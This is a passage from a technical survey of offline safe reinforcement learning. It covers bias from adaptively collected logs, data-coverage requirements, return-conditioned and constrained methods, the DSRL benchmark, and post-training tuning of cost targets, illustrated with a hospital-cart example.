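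In one of the paper's examples, a doctor prescribes based on past experience and a conversation with the patient. The setting covers the doctor's experience if the log contains it, but the conversation may be a hidden cause, like the unrecorded traffic.

Madhow and colleagues base their central argument on an imaginary machine with one tape for each combination of step, state and action. Before data collection begins, the machine fills each tape with next states drawn independently from the environment's distribution. Whenever a policy takes an action, the machine reads the next entry from the corresponding tape. The resulting log has the same distribution as a real one, and the choice of policies affects only how many entries the machine reads from each tape. In the coin example, the tape contains fair tosses and the person reads one or two of them.

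For any number $j$ fixed in advance, the first $j$ entries are independent, so standard bounds on the error apply to them. But the number of entries actually read may depend on their contents, so Madhow and colleagues make the bound hold simultaneously for every possible number from 1 to the number of episodes $n$. This adds only a logarithmic factor.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a log of 1,000 episodes contains 100 visits to some state and action. If the number of visits had been fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would put the average reward within 0.14 of the true mean with 95% probability. Making the bound hold for all 1,000 possible visit counts increases the margin to 0.23. The average is still biased, but the wider margin allows for the bias.

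The argument allows the policy to change within an episode. For example, if the recordings also include the rewards and costs, it holds for an operator who slows down after a recorded near miss.

Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks faster, the error in the estimated return of a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_t^{\pi}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}[V^{\pi}_{t+1}(s')]}{n_t(s,a)}}.$$

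Here $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, $n_t(s,a)$ is the number of times this happened in the log, and $V^{\pi}_{t+1}(s')$ is the expected return from the next state $s'$ onwards. Visits are therefore most useful where the new policy often goes and the return depends heavily on the next state. If the environment is deterministic, the variance is zero and the error shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

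In the worst case, this bound is $\sqrt H$ times the best one for independent episodes, or 10 times for episodes of 100 steps. Madhow and colleagues point out that an analyst can close the gap by discarding data. The analyst finds the smallest number of visits to any combination, $N$, and keeps only the first $N$ visits to each. They treat the remaining records as independent once $N$ is known.

Discarding data in this way doesn't remove the bias. In the coin example, if the option is the least-tried one and $N$ is 2, the first toss must have been a 1. It is safer to fix the number in advance, at a level that every combination is almost certain to reach.

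### Good exploration on average is not enough

The bound is useful only if the log contains enough visits. Madhow and colleagues prove that a collection rule can explore well on average and still fail to guarantee this. Their counterexample can be adapted to the cart. In each run, the cart goes to the east or west wing with equal probability, and then turns left or right. The first run turns left. Later runs all turn left if the first run went east, and alternate between left and right if it went west.

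On average, about a quarter of the runs turn right, but half of all possible logs contain no right turn. Suppose turning left always gives a reward of 0, and turning right gives either 0 in every run or 1 in every run. A log without right turns looks the same in both cases, so any estimate of the value of turning right is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Every method therefore has at least a one in four chance of an error this large in at least one of the two cases, even with a million runs.

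Madhow and colleagues therefore assume that, with high probability, the actual numbers of visits are high enough. An analyst can check these numbers directly in a given log, at least when there are few states and actions.

### Does the bias show up in practice?

To look for bias, Madhow and colleagues simulated a small problem with two states, two actions and five steps. They collected 1,000 episodes with UCB-VI, a relative of UCB1 for longer decision problems, and repeated this 10,000 times. For each log, they made a "shadow" log by running the same sequence of policies again on fresh episodes. The shadow results therefore did not influence which policies were chosen. In the coin example, a shadow log would contain one or two fresh tosses, with an expected mean of 0.5.

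When the target was a poor policy, estimates from the adaptive logs tended to be lower than those from the shadow logs, but both 95% confidence intervals for the average error included zero. When the target was the optimal policy, the order was reversed, and that difference may not be meaningful either. Typical errors were the same size for both kinds of log. Madhow and colleagues call this weak evidence of negative bias, and it suggests that the bias matters little in a small, well-explored problem.

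Someone who controls data collection can also use a shadow log as a practical remedy. They run each policy twice, use only the first run to choose later policies, and give the analyst only the second. Given the policies, the analyst's episodes are independent, so a bound for non-adaptive data applies if exploration is good enough. This requires twice as many episodes.

### Learning from adaptive data

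Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that adaptive collection between episodes need not slow down policy learning either. They analyse three ways of making pessimistic value estimates. One takes the lowest estimate that fits the data, another penalises high estimates, and a third draws an estimate at random from a distribution that favours low ones. If the class of value functions is rich enough, all three methods have a suboptimality of at most about

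$$HB\sqrt{\frac{D\,\mathcal C(\pi)}{K}}$$

relative to any comparison policy $\pi$. Here $K$ is the number of episodes, $B$ limits the size of the return, and $D$ measures the size of the classes of functions and policies. For the method with a penalty, an earlier result had assumed independent episodes and still gave a slower rate, $K^{-1/3}$.

The quantity $\mathcal C(\pi)$ measures how poorly the log covers the comparison policy. Leaving out a small allowance for error, it is the smallest number for which

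$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\big)^2 \le \mathcal C(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g^2]$$

at every step and for every difference $g$ between two value functions in the class. The average on the left is over states and actions under $\pi$, and the one on the right is over those under all the behaviour policies in the log. Take a one-step problem with two options. If the behaviour policies chose option B with an average probability of 1%, then $\mathcal C$ is 100 for the policy that always chooses B. With 10,000 episodes, the bound is then about as large as it would be with 100 episodes in which every behaviour policy chose B.

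When the log is adaptive, these behaviour policies depend on earlier results, so $\mathcal C(\pi)$ is random. The example of the cart with two wings shows that the average of $\mathcal C(\pi)$ over possible logs can be misleading.

Ganesaraman and Kosorok study health apps that recommend treatments to a group of patients and re-estimate the policy after each batch of data. The algorithm pools data from all patients, so each patient's later treatment depends on everyone's earlier results. Each patient's whole follow-up is one long record, so the policy also reacts to earlier results in the same record.

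Their method, V-learning, estimates the value $V^{\pi}$ of a policy from an equation that holds whatever the behaviour policy was. With $\mu_t$ for the probabilities that the app used at time $t$, $u_t$ for the benefit to the patient and $\gamma$ for the discount factor,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_t(a_t \mid s_t)}\big(u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\;\Big|\;\text{past data}, s_t\right] = 0.$$

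Importance weighting makes the average run over the actions of $\pi$. For those actions, the value of a state equals the expected benefit plus the discounted value of the next state, so the bracket averages to zero. Revising the behaviour policy changes which states appear in the data but not this equation.

Ganesaraman and Kosorok prove that confidence intervals based on V-learning become accurate as the number of patients grows. In simulations with many patients, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The proof assumes that every treatment keeps a positive probability in every state and that the value functions are exactly linear in known features. If they are only approximately linear, the average may differ from zero by an amount that depends on the states visited, and the behaviour policy then affects the answer again.

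For return-conditioned policies, revising the behaviour policy between episodes affects only part of Wachi and colleagues' argument. If each episode has its own Markov policy, the averaged behaviour is reward-independent, as it was with the bold and the cautious operator, so Theorem 5 can still apply to it.

In Theorem 4, only the estimation error relies on independent episodes. This matters in the example of the cart with two wings, where a target return that requires a right turn may have good return coverage when averaged over all possible logs, even though half the logs contain no run that reaches it.

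### Logs of learners that improve

A learning algorithm that works well takes bad actions less and less often. Suppose UCB1 chooses between two options whose average rewards differ by 0.5. Wang and colleagues approximate its behaviour by finding the numbers of tries at which both options have the same score. This gives about 36 tries of the worse option after 1,000 rounds and about 108 after a million. The log is a thousand times longer but has only three times as many records of the worse option, whose share has fallen from 3.6% to 0.01%.

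If one option is worse because it causes accidents, a learner that avoids accidents records less and less information per episode about what causes them. Most of its log comes from the later, safer policies.

Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, examine how useful such logs are to a learner that can then keep learning by acting, possibly in a somewhat different environment. They measure coverage by $\tau$, the information per episode in the direction that the log explores least. If $\tau$ stays constant as the log grows, every part of the problem receives a steady share of the data. When the behaviour policy concentrates on the best actions, $\tau$ can fall towards zero.

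For logs produced by UCB1, Zhang and Sinclair find that the coverage $\tau$ depends on how different the options are. If the largest gap between the best option and any other is of order $M^{-p}$ for a log of $M$ rounds, with $p$ between 0 and 0.5, then $\tau$ is at least of order $M^{2p-1}$. With a million rounds and $p = 0.25$, ignoring constant factors, the gap is about 0.03 and $\tau$ is at least 0.001. The total information in the least explored direction, $\tau M$, is at least of order $M^{2p}$, or 1,000 in this case, so more rounds add information even as the coverage per round falls. Smaller gaps make the log more useful because UCB1 takes longer to find the best option and tries the others more often in the meantime.

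A single neglected option is enough to make $\tau$ very small, even if the log covers everything else well. An offline learner that only has to match a well-recorded policy may not need data on that option, so a low $\tau$ is not always a problem.

Low coverage matters more if the environment has changed since the recording. In Zhang and Sinclair's analysis, the amount the environment can change before the log stops being useful shrinks in proportion to $\tau$. Their algorithm also makes an estimate from new experience alone, so its guarantee is never worse than it would be without the log.

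## How does the coverage of the data limit safe policy learning?

Coverage is how well the log represents the states, actions or returns that the learned policy will encounter, and different methods need different kinds of coverage. A log can still have gaps when the operator ignores past costs. If nobody ever drove the hospital cart through the lobby, an algorithm cannot infer what happens there from any assumption about the operator.

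### Three kinds of coverage

Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the average share of an episode's steps at which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $d^{\beta}(s,a)$ be the same share for the behaviour policy. Full coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and all } s, a.$$

The full-coverage assumption requires the log to include every state that any policy could reach. Fu and colleagues consider this rarely realistic when there are many states or actions. They add that many methods that rely on the assumption become unstable or don't converge when it fails.

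A weaker requirement concerns a single comparison policy, usually the best one. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, measure it with the concentrability coefficient

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)}.$$

If the comparison policy spends 20% of its steps driving fast in the corridor, the operator spends 4%, and no other ratio is larger, then $C^{\pi}$ is 5. If the operator never drove fast there, $C^{\pi}$ is infinite.

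Return coverage is the probability $\alpha$ or density $\eta_z$ with which the behaviour policy reaches the target. It concerns whole episodes rather than single steps. A log may have good coverage of one kind and none of another.

| Method | What the log must cover |
|---|---|
| Value learning that has to evaluate every policy it tries | Everything those policies might do |
| The importance-weighting method of Fu and colleagues | Every policy in the class being considered |
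| Value learning with pessimism | The comparison policy |
| The constrained method of Ko and colleagues | The best policy that satisfies the constraint |
| Return conditioning | The target return, and the states that the resulting policy visits |

### Return coverage and the error bound

Both theorems about return-conditioned policies divide by the return coverage. Take five steps and a probability of surprises, $\epsilon$, of 0.001. In the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a fall in coverage from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the bound from

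$$0.001 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.5} + 2\right) \times 25 = 0.1 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.001 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.05} + 2\right) \times 25 = 0.55.$$

Wachi and colleagues' bound for the case without ordinary noise is $2\bar C_z H^2\epsilon/\eta_z$. If the density of the target never exceeds 1 after any history, $\bar C_z$ is 1, and the same fall in coverage raises the bound from 0.1 to 1.0. An error of 0.1 may be acceptable for a target cost of 0.75, but an error of 1.0 makes the target meaningless because it is larger than the target itself.

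Unexpected outcomes happen about equally often whatever the target is, so when few episodes reach the target, a large share of those that do may have reached it by luck.

A density of 0.05 is not unusually low, because over five steps the pair of totals lies in a square with sides of length 5, where the average density is 1/25, or 0.04. For episodes of 100 steps, the average density is 0.0001. The totals in a real log usually fall in a small part of the square, where the density is higher, but then $\bar C_z$ tends to be higher too. Since $\bar C_z$ is at least as large as $\eta_z$, the bound is at least $2H^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps, it can therefore be below 1 only if surprises occur at a rate of less than one in 20,000 steps, however good the coverage.

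The usual choice of targets makes the coverage problem worse. According to Wachi and colleagues, users of the constrained decision transformer typically set the target return to the highest in the dataset and the target cost to the safety limit. Perhaps only one recorded episode reached that return, and its cost may have been far above the limit. When Wachi and colleagues kept the target return at the level of the best recorded episodes and varied the target cost, some trained policies exceeded the target cost, some stayed far below it, and some did one or the other depending on the target. Poor coverage probably contributed, although they did not isolate it from other causes.

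They choose the target by trial after training. They start from a cautious target known to be safe, run the policy, and fit a Gaussian process that predicts actual totals from targets. They then try only targets for which the upper end of the predicted range of costs is within the limit. If the model's assumptions hold, every target they try is safe with high probability. However, they acknowledge that finding the best target does not guarantee a policy close to the best possible. Adjusting the two numbers in the target can't make up for a log that has no good safe episodes to imitate.

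### A target that needs millions of episodes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which only the operator's choices are random, yet useful targets cannot be reached. In a version with the cart, the operator first enters corridor A or corridor B with equal probability, and ten more steps follow. In A, each step of driving on earns 1, but the operator drives on only 10% of the time and otherwise parks, earning nothing for the rest of the run. In B, each step of driving on earns 0.5, and the operator drives on half the time and otherwise parks, with the same result.

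The best policy enters A and keeps driving the whole way, for a return of 10. The highest possible return from B is 5. For a return-conditioned policy, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities of entering A.

| Target return | Episodes per million through A | Episodes per million through B | Probability of entering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 62,500 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 450 | 3,906 | 0.10 |
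| 5 | 4.5 | 488 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

As the target return rises to 5, the policy becomes less likely to enter the better corridor, because long runs of driving on are much rarer there. Only targets of 6 or more are specific to A, and such returns occur once in two million episodes. If the corridor has twenty steps instead of ten, a useful target has to exceed 10, and the operator reaches one about once in 200 billion episodes. In general, Brandfonbrener and colleagues put the number of episodes needed at about $10^{H/2}$.

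In this example, the operator chooses actions from the current state alone, so behaviour does not depend on past rewards, and the environment is deterministic. With unlimited data, the policy would achieve a target return of 3 exactly, as guaranteed, but that target is well below the best return.

Value learning needs far less data because it can join up separate steps. The operator drives on at least once in corridor A in 5% of episodes, so a log of 100 episodes contains an example with probability above 99%. One example shows that driving on earns 1 and leaves the cart in A. The algorithm can apply the same fact repeatedly: driving on is worth 1 with one step left, 2 with two steps left and 10 with ten steps left. The same calculation for B gives 5, so the learned policy enters A even though no recorded run stayed there for long. (A pessimistic method would want more than one example.)

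This works because the corridor has the same rules at every step. If the reward for driving on could change from step to step, the algorithm would need an example of driving on at each step. In A, the operator drives on at the tenth step only once in 20 billion episodes, so value learning would then need exponentially many episodes too.

The error bounds for the two approaches also depend differently on coverage. For $N$ episodes, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare bounds that, leaving out other factors, are of order

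$$\frac{C}{\alpha} H^2 N^{-1/4} \quad\text{and}\quad H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}$$

for return conditioning and pessimistic value learning. If $\alpha$ falls to a tenth, the first bound requires 10,000 times as many episodes to return to its earlier value. If the state-action coverage gets ten times worse, the second requires ten times as many. The comparison flatters value learning somewhat, because the second bound belongs to an algorithm that nobody can run efficiently. For the practical version, the square root becomes a fifth root. Nor is it clear that the fourth root for return conditioning is the best possible.

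In an experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a point that moved at random across a plane, with a bias towards the top right. The goal region in the middle gave a reward of 1, and a ring around it gave −1. A random path to the goal usually spent more time in the ring than at the goal, so few recorded returns, if any, were positive. Return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. They did well on the same paths when the reward increased gradually towards the goal, although a value-learning method still did better.

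Return conditioning can also beat value learning. It did so on 25 human demonstrations of manipulating a pen, which covered few states but had high returns. The simple value-learning method it was compared with was unstable on so little data. Value learning recovered on 5,000 expert episodes of the same task.

### High reward and low cost together

A safety constraint means the data must cover more, because the policy needs a high return and a low cost in the same run. Suppose the cart's route has an empty stretch followed by a crowded corridor. On the empty stretch, driving fast earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.1, and driving slowly earns 0.4 at no cost. In the corridor, driving fast earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.8, and driving slowly earns 0.4 at a cost of 0.1. Half the recorded runs come from a bold operator who always drives fast, and half from a cautious one who always drives slowly.

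| Policy | Return | Cost return | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1.8 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Always slow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Fast on the empty stretch, slow in the corridor | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0% |

With a limit of 0.2, the third policy is the best. Each of its two actions appears in half the logged runs, so its concentrability coefficient is 2. The log therefore covers the policy well state by state, but its return coverage is zero.

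Looking at returns and costs separately would hide the gap. A user might ask for a return of 1.8 at a cost of 0.1 because half the runs reach each of these totals, but no run reaches both. Liu and colleagues' copying step would teach the policy to respond to this request with the best recorded run within the cost limit. That run has a return of 0.8, so the policy would be safe but would give up 0.5 of return.

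Value learning could find the third policy here because the log contains both of its parts, but it could not find a route that nobody took, such as a service lift that is fast and free of people.

*OASIS* (2024) calls the two operators' kinds of data "tempting" and "conservative". A tempting policy has a higher expected return than the best safe policy, but only by breaking the limit. A conservative policy has a lower return and a lower cost than the best safe policy. Many offline methods keep the learned policy close to the data, which makes it unsafe if the data are tempting and overly cautious if they are conservative. *OASIS* notes that both kinds of dataset are common, because an optimal policy is rarely available to collect the data. It reshapes the dataset before training with a diffusion model, a type of generative model. The generated data can help only to the extent that the model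 correctly predicts what would have happened, and it has to learn that from the same log.

### Theory for constrained learning

Constrained methods commonly look for the policy with the highest return minus a weight times the cost. They raise the weight if that policy's cost exceeds the limit and lower it if the cost is within the limit.

Setting the penalty weight requires estimating the current policy's cost, but policies tried during training may reach situations that are missing from the log. For example, an early policy might send the cart through the lobby. If the estimated cost there is too low, the penalty weight falls and the next policy takes even more risks. Ko and colleagues give this as the reason some earlier methods need data that covers much more than a single good policy. Of the four earlier algorithms they compare with their own, two lack a guarantee under partial coverage.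 The other two have one, but require knowing a reference policy or the distribution that produced the data.

*Ko and colleagues'* algorithm avoids this by giving each recorded state and action a weight,

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)},$$

and estimating return and cost as weighted averages over the log. The weights can't exceed a chosen number $C^*$. An action that never appears in the log has no record to put a weight on, so the algorithm can't credit a policy with rewards from the lobby.

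The guarantee compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, $\pi^*$. For $n$ recorded steps, with returns, costs and the limit $b$ all expressed as discounted averages per step, it can be written as

$$J_r(\hat\pi) \ge J_r(\pi^*) - \varepsilon_n, \qquad J_g(\hat\pi) \le b + \varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is of order

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{size of the function and policy classes})}{n}}.$$

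The same error therefore bounds both the lost return and the constraint violation. Suppose the logarithm is 10 and the constant factors are 1. With 10,000 records and a $C^*$ of 2, the error is about 0.06. If $C^*$ is 20, the error rises to 0.63, and getting it back to 0.06 takes a million records. An engineer who can't accept any violation could train with a stricter limit, but then the data has to cover the best policy under that limit.

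The theorem needs three further conditions:

- The log must cover $\pi^*$ with a concentrability coefficient of at most $C^*$, and the user must know this number in advance.
- Some policy must satisfy the constraint with a margin $\varphi$ to spare. This keeps the price of cost below $1/\varphi$.
- The class of value functions must contain the values of every policy that the algorithm may consider. Without some such assumption, Ko and colleagues show, the optimisation can settle on a policy that is not the best even when the classes contain the right answer.

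Ko and colleagues point out that a user can create the margin by relaxing the constraint slightly, which in a safety problem means accepting more cost. The theorem requires this relaxation when the limit is zero and costs are never negative, because no policy can then stay strictly below the limit.

For problems without a constraint, Ko and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers. With a constraint, their theorem compares the method only with the best safe policy. If a hospital's log covers a good safe policy but not the best one, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will do nearly as well as the good one.

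*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) achieves the same dependence on sample size for linear Markov decision processes, using an efficient algorithm that requires only partial coverage.

Ko and colleagues' theorem assumes that the records are independent single steps, each with a next state drawn from the environment. Picking one step at random from each independent episode produces such records. The theorem does not assume that behaviour is independent of rewards. If the state is complete and the records are sampled this way, an operator who reacts to past costs affects only the data's coverage.

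### Staying inside safe data

Narrow coverage can also protect a policy. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained algorithms on recordings of a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. They set the true rewards to zero, replaced them with random numbers or reversed their sign. The learned policies often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and kept the robot upright for longer.

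Their explanation is that pessimism about states and actions missing from the log also makes a learner avoid anything that might lead there later. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote down. With $\tilde r$ for the possibly wrong reward, it is

$$\max_{\pi} J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le 0, \qquad c(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the data never include } (s,a), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

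If the data include only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, the learned policy will with high probability visit only safe states. The operators who collected the data need not have acted safely, because an engineer can remove the unsafe states afterwards.

In a grid world with lava, Li and colleagues stopped each recorded episode when it touched the lava. A policy trained by behaviour cloning copied the early steps of those episodes along with the other episodes, and failed. Pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm from Jin and colleagues, treated the stopped episodes as the worst possible outcome and reached the goal with each of three wrong rewards.

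Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Training with wrong rewards did little harm where bad behaviour ended episodes early or where an expert had produced the data. It did more harm on hopping and walking data from several different policies, where a new policy could stay close to the recorded data in many ways, some of them bad. On a running task where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, policies trained with wrong rewards were mostly no better than the recorded behaviour.

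They conclude that wider coverage raises the best performance available with the right reward but can make a learner more sensitive to a wrong one. For example, if the cart's log contains only slow driving in the corridor, a pessimistic learner drives slowly there even if its reward includes speed but leaves out people. Adding the bold operator's runs gives that learner recorded examples of fast driving that it can follow. The experimental datasets differ in more than coverage, so a stronger test would widen the coverage of a single dataset in steps and hold everything else fixed.

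To test safety directly, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost above zero from datasets for Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with safety costs. Two ordinary pessimistic algorithms trained on the remaining data performed about as well as the best specialised safe algorithm for each task, which used the full dataset and was given the cost limit. Costs were generally low except on tasks that involve moving in a circle, where the specialised algorithms also did poorly. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

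This kind of deletion needs care when costs are noisy. In the original corridor, where one fast step in four is a near miss, deleting the near misses lowers the apparent average cost of driving fast from 0.275 to 0.1. Pessimism doesn't correct this, because the data cover fast driving in the corridor well.

If a camera records "person close by" as a state, the engineer can filter the log better by deleting the steps that start in that state and keeping those that lead to it. Fast driving leads to that state one time in four, and the filtered log has no data on what happens next, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner avoids driving fast. This protection depends on the recorded state showing the danger.

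### Do unsafe episodes help?

Other methods learn from unsafe data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) argues that a dataset should contain both demonstrations that reach the goal and demonstrations that deliberately break the constraints, so that the learner can find the boundary of the safe region. It adds that unsupervised exploration can easily generate plenty of data, and that the hard part is balancing quality and quantity.

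This conflicts less with the result of Li and colleagues than it may seem to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* prepares a policy that will continue to learn by acting, and so will come close to the boundary whether or not its earlier data covered it. Li and colleagues study a policy that stays within its data. That policy can't distinguish dangerous unrecorded actions from harmless ones, so it avoids both. If all recorded speeds are below a brisk walk, it will not exceed them even where going faster is safe.

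*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) learns from unsafe episodes without acting in the world. It labels every episode that exceeds the cost limit as undesirable and picks desirable examples from the safe episodes, favouring those with higher returns. It then uses a classifier of episodes to train a policy to produce desirable episodes with high probability.

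*SafeMIL* (2025) needs much less labelling. In its experiments, the learner receives 50 episodes marked as non-preferred and 200 unlabelled episodes, some good and some bad. The paper reports lower costs than the competing methods without a loss of reward.

*OSIL* (2026) uses the same kind of data. On a task in which a simulated robot circles within boundaries, it kept 50 non-preferred episodes and varied the number of unlabelled ones from 100 to 673. Performance fell gradually as the unlabelled set shrank, but stayed ahead of the other methods at every size. The experiment shows the value of more unlabelled data, but not how many unsafe examples a learner needs, because that number stayed at 50. The part of OSIL's training objective that separates the two kinds of episode lowered costs markedly on all but one of the tasks tested.

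When costs are noisy, whether unsafe records help also depends on the learning method. For example, suppose the cost limit is 0.1 for a single step in the original corridor. Driving slowly earns a reward of 0.4 at a cost of 0.1, and driving fast earns 0.9 at an average cost of 0.275.

A value-learning method trained on all the fast runs can estimate that driving fast has an average cost of 0.275, which is over the limit, so it will learn to drive slowly. Deleting the near misses from the log would make it unsafe. A return-conditioned policy is instead made unsafe by the lucky fast runs. If the log contains only slow driving, the highest recorded return at a cost of 0.1 is 0.4, and a policy conditioned on that return is safe. Adding fast driving to the log raises the highest return to 0.9, which three in four fast runs reach at the same cost. A user who picks the highest return within the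 limit then gets a policy that always drives fast, at nearly three times the permitted average cost.

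## What do the benchmarks show, and does their data meet the assumption?

The standard test for offline safe methods is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a public collection of about 75,000 episodes from 38 simulated tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues, whose group also proposed the constrained decision transformer, released it with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Wachi and colleagues test their method on nine of the tasks, so it matters whether the data satisfy their assumptions.

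### Tasks and recordings

| Simulator | Tasks | Episodes | Steps per episode | What the learner controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 | 500 or 1,000 | A simple robot or a car, in tasks called Goal, Button, Push and Circle |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | 11,399 | 1,000 | A simulated body that walks, hops or swims under a speed limit |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 | 100 to 500 | A ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant", in tasks called Run and Circle |
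| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | A car in traffic |

According to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the robot in the Circle tasks of Bullet-Safety-Gym earns reward by following a circular track at high speed and incurs costs when it leaves a safe region. In the driving tasks, costs come from collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

Liu and colleagues recorded data for the robot tasks by training seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms by trial and error in the simulator. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training so that the log would contain both cautious and reckless episodes. For the driving tasks, they used the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for following other cars, with settings that made the car more or less aggressive.

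They then merged the episodes for each task and applied a density filter, which discarded some episodes where many had nearly the same return and cost return. The remaining episodes therefore cover the possible totals more evenly than the original policies did. The highest cost return in a dataset ranges from 40 for a car in a Run task to 400 for a car in a Circle task.

In the velocity and Bullet tasks, which Liu and colleagues describe as largely deterministic, the best recorded return tends to rise with the cost. They call the Goal, Button and Push tasks highly stochastic and find no clear trend there, because the starting layout is random. A robot that happens to start with a clear path to its goal can earn a high return with zero cost.

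### Does the data meet the assumption?

Liu and colleagues define DSRL's costs and rewards as noise-free functions of the state, the action and the next state. Under this definition, the history of states and actions determines every past cost and reward, so reward-independent behaviour holds automatically. The randomness they describe is in the starting layout, the roads and the traffic, all of which belong to the state.

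But the definition refers to the simulator's full state, and the log contains only observations, which are lists of 7 to 261 numbers. The documentation does not say whether the cost can be worked out from these numbers. For example, if a navigation robot hits an obstacle that its sensors miss, two steps that look identical in the log could have different costs. This is probably a minor problem where the cost depends on the robot's own speed or position, and a more serious one where it depends on obstacles or other cars.

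The recorded policies probably did not react to past costs within an episode either. In the paper's definition, a policy depends only on the current state, and the driving rules respond to traffic. However, some of the seven algorithms can update their policy during an episode, and whether they did is not documented. If a collision at step 200 leads to an update that makes the robot more cautious at step 600, behaviour has reacted to a cost, even though each version of the policy depends only on the current state.

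Training revised the robots' policies between episodes. Four of the seven algorithms, for example, penalise costs and adjust the penalty according to whether recent costs exceed the limit. The episodes are therefore not independent draws from one policy, although Wachi and colleagues assume they are when they analyse the estimation error. The documentation mentions no such revision for the driving data.

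The density filter may also create a dependence that the policies never had. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 by chance, and the policy then takes a risky action (cost 1) or a cautious one (cost 0) with equal probability, whatever the first cost was. Half the episodes have a total of 1, and a quarter each have totals of 0 and 2. A filter that discards half of the episodes with a total of 1 makes the three totals equally common, but it also changes how the policy appears to behave:

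| First cost | Risky actions before filtering | Risky actions after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

In the filtered log, behaviour appears to become more reckless after a high cost. This can't happen if the recorded states and actions determine the costs. Even then, if the next state is random, the filter can make rare outcomes look more common than they are.

The published files are not enough to settle much of this. Each dataset has seven fields: observations, next observations, actions, rewards, costs and two markers for the end of an episode. No field records which algorithm chose an action, how probable that action was, which cost limit applied or how far training had progressed. The paper does not report how many episodes the filter removed, and it refers readers to the code for the training settings.

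In some datasets, the behaviour policies could not have reacted to costs because the costs were added after recording. In *SaFormer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took existing robot recordings that had no safety costs and added costs based on the torque the robot used. The policies could still have reacted to rewards.

### How far the constrained decision transformer misses its target

In the original DSRL results, return conditioning has trouble mainly in the Goal, Button and Push tasks. Liu and colleagues trained each method three times and tested it with three cost limits, using 20 episodes per test. On average over these tests, the constrained decision transformer exceeded the limit in 9 of the 12 Goal, Button and Push tasks, but in only 3 of the 13 velocity and Bullet tasks.

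This fits the theory that randomness in the environment harms return-conditioned policies, but episode length may also matter. For a car on a circular track, the transformer's cost was 0.95 times the limit in the Bullet version, and 1.73 and 2.53 times in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. Liu and colleagues describe the Circle tasks in the two simulators as almost identical, except that Safety-Gymnasium has longer episodes and shorter simulation steps.

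Wachi and colleagues set the target cost to the limit of 20. Although they used only velocity and Bullet tasks, they found costs well above and well below the target. The ant in the Circle task averaged a cost of 44.6, more than twice the target, while the two-legged walker in the velocity task averaged only 0.2.

With a limit and target of 40, the same ant policy had an average cost of 31.6, so the lower target produced the higher cost. An engineer who lowers the target after an overshoot could therefore increase the cost.

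Falling short of the target cost is harmless if a higher cost would not increase the return. The transformer's half-cheetah, for example, had a cost of 0.6 and a return close to the best in the data. But the hopper, with a cost of 2.4, had a return well below what the same policy could achieve within the limit.

### Tuning the target after training

Wachi and colleagues correct these misses by testing the trained policy in the environment. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), works as follows:

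1. Train a constrained decision transformer on the log, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Choose a starting target that is known to be safe. For the ant in the Circle task, the starting range was a target return of 250 to 300 and a target cost of 0 to 5.
3. Run the policy with this target for 20 episodes, and record the average return and cost.
4. Fit two Gaussian processes to the results so far, one for the return and one for the cost. For every target, including untested ones, they give a prediction and a standard deviation.
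5. Add new targets to the safe set if the upper bound on their cost is within the limit.
6. Among the safe targets that might help to enlarge the set, test the one whose cost is most uncertain. Repeat from step 4 until the uncertainty is small.
7. Then test the safe targets that could have the highest return, and keep the final choice for regular use.

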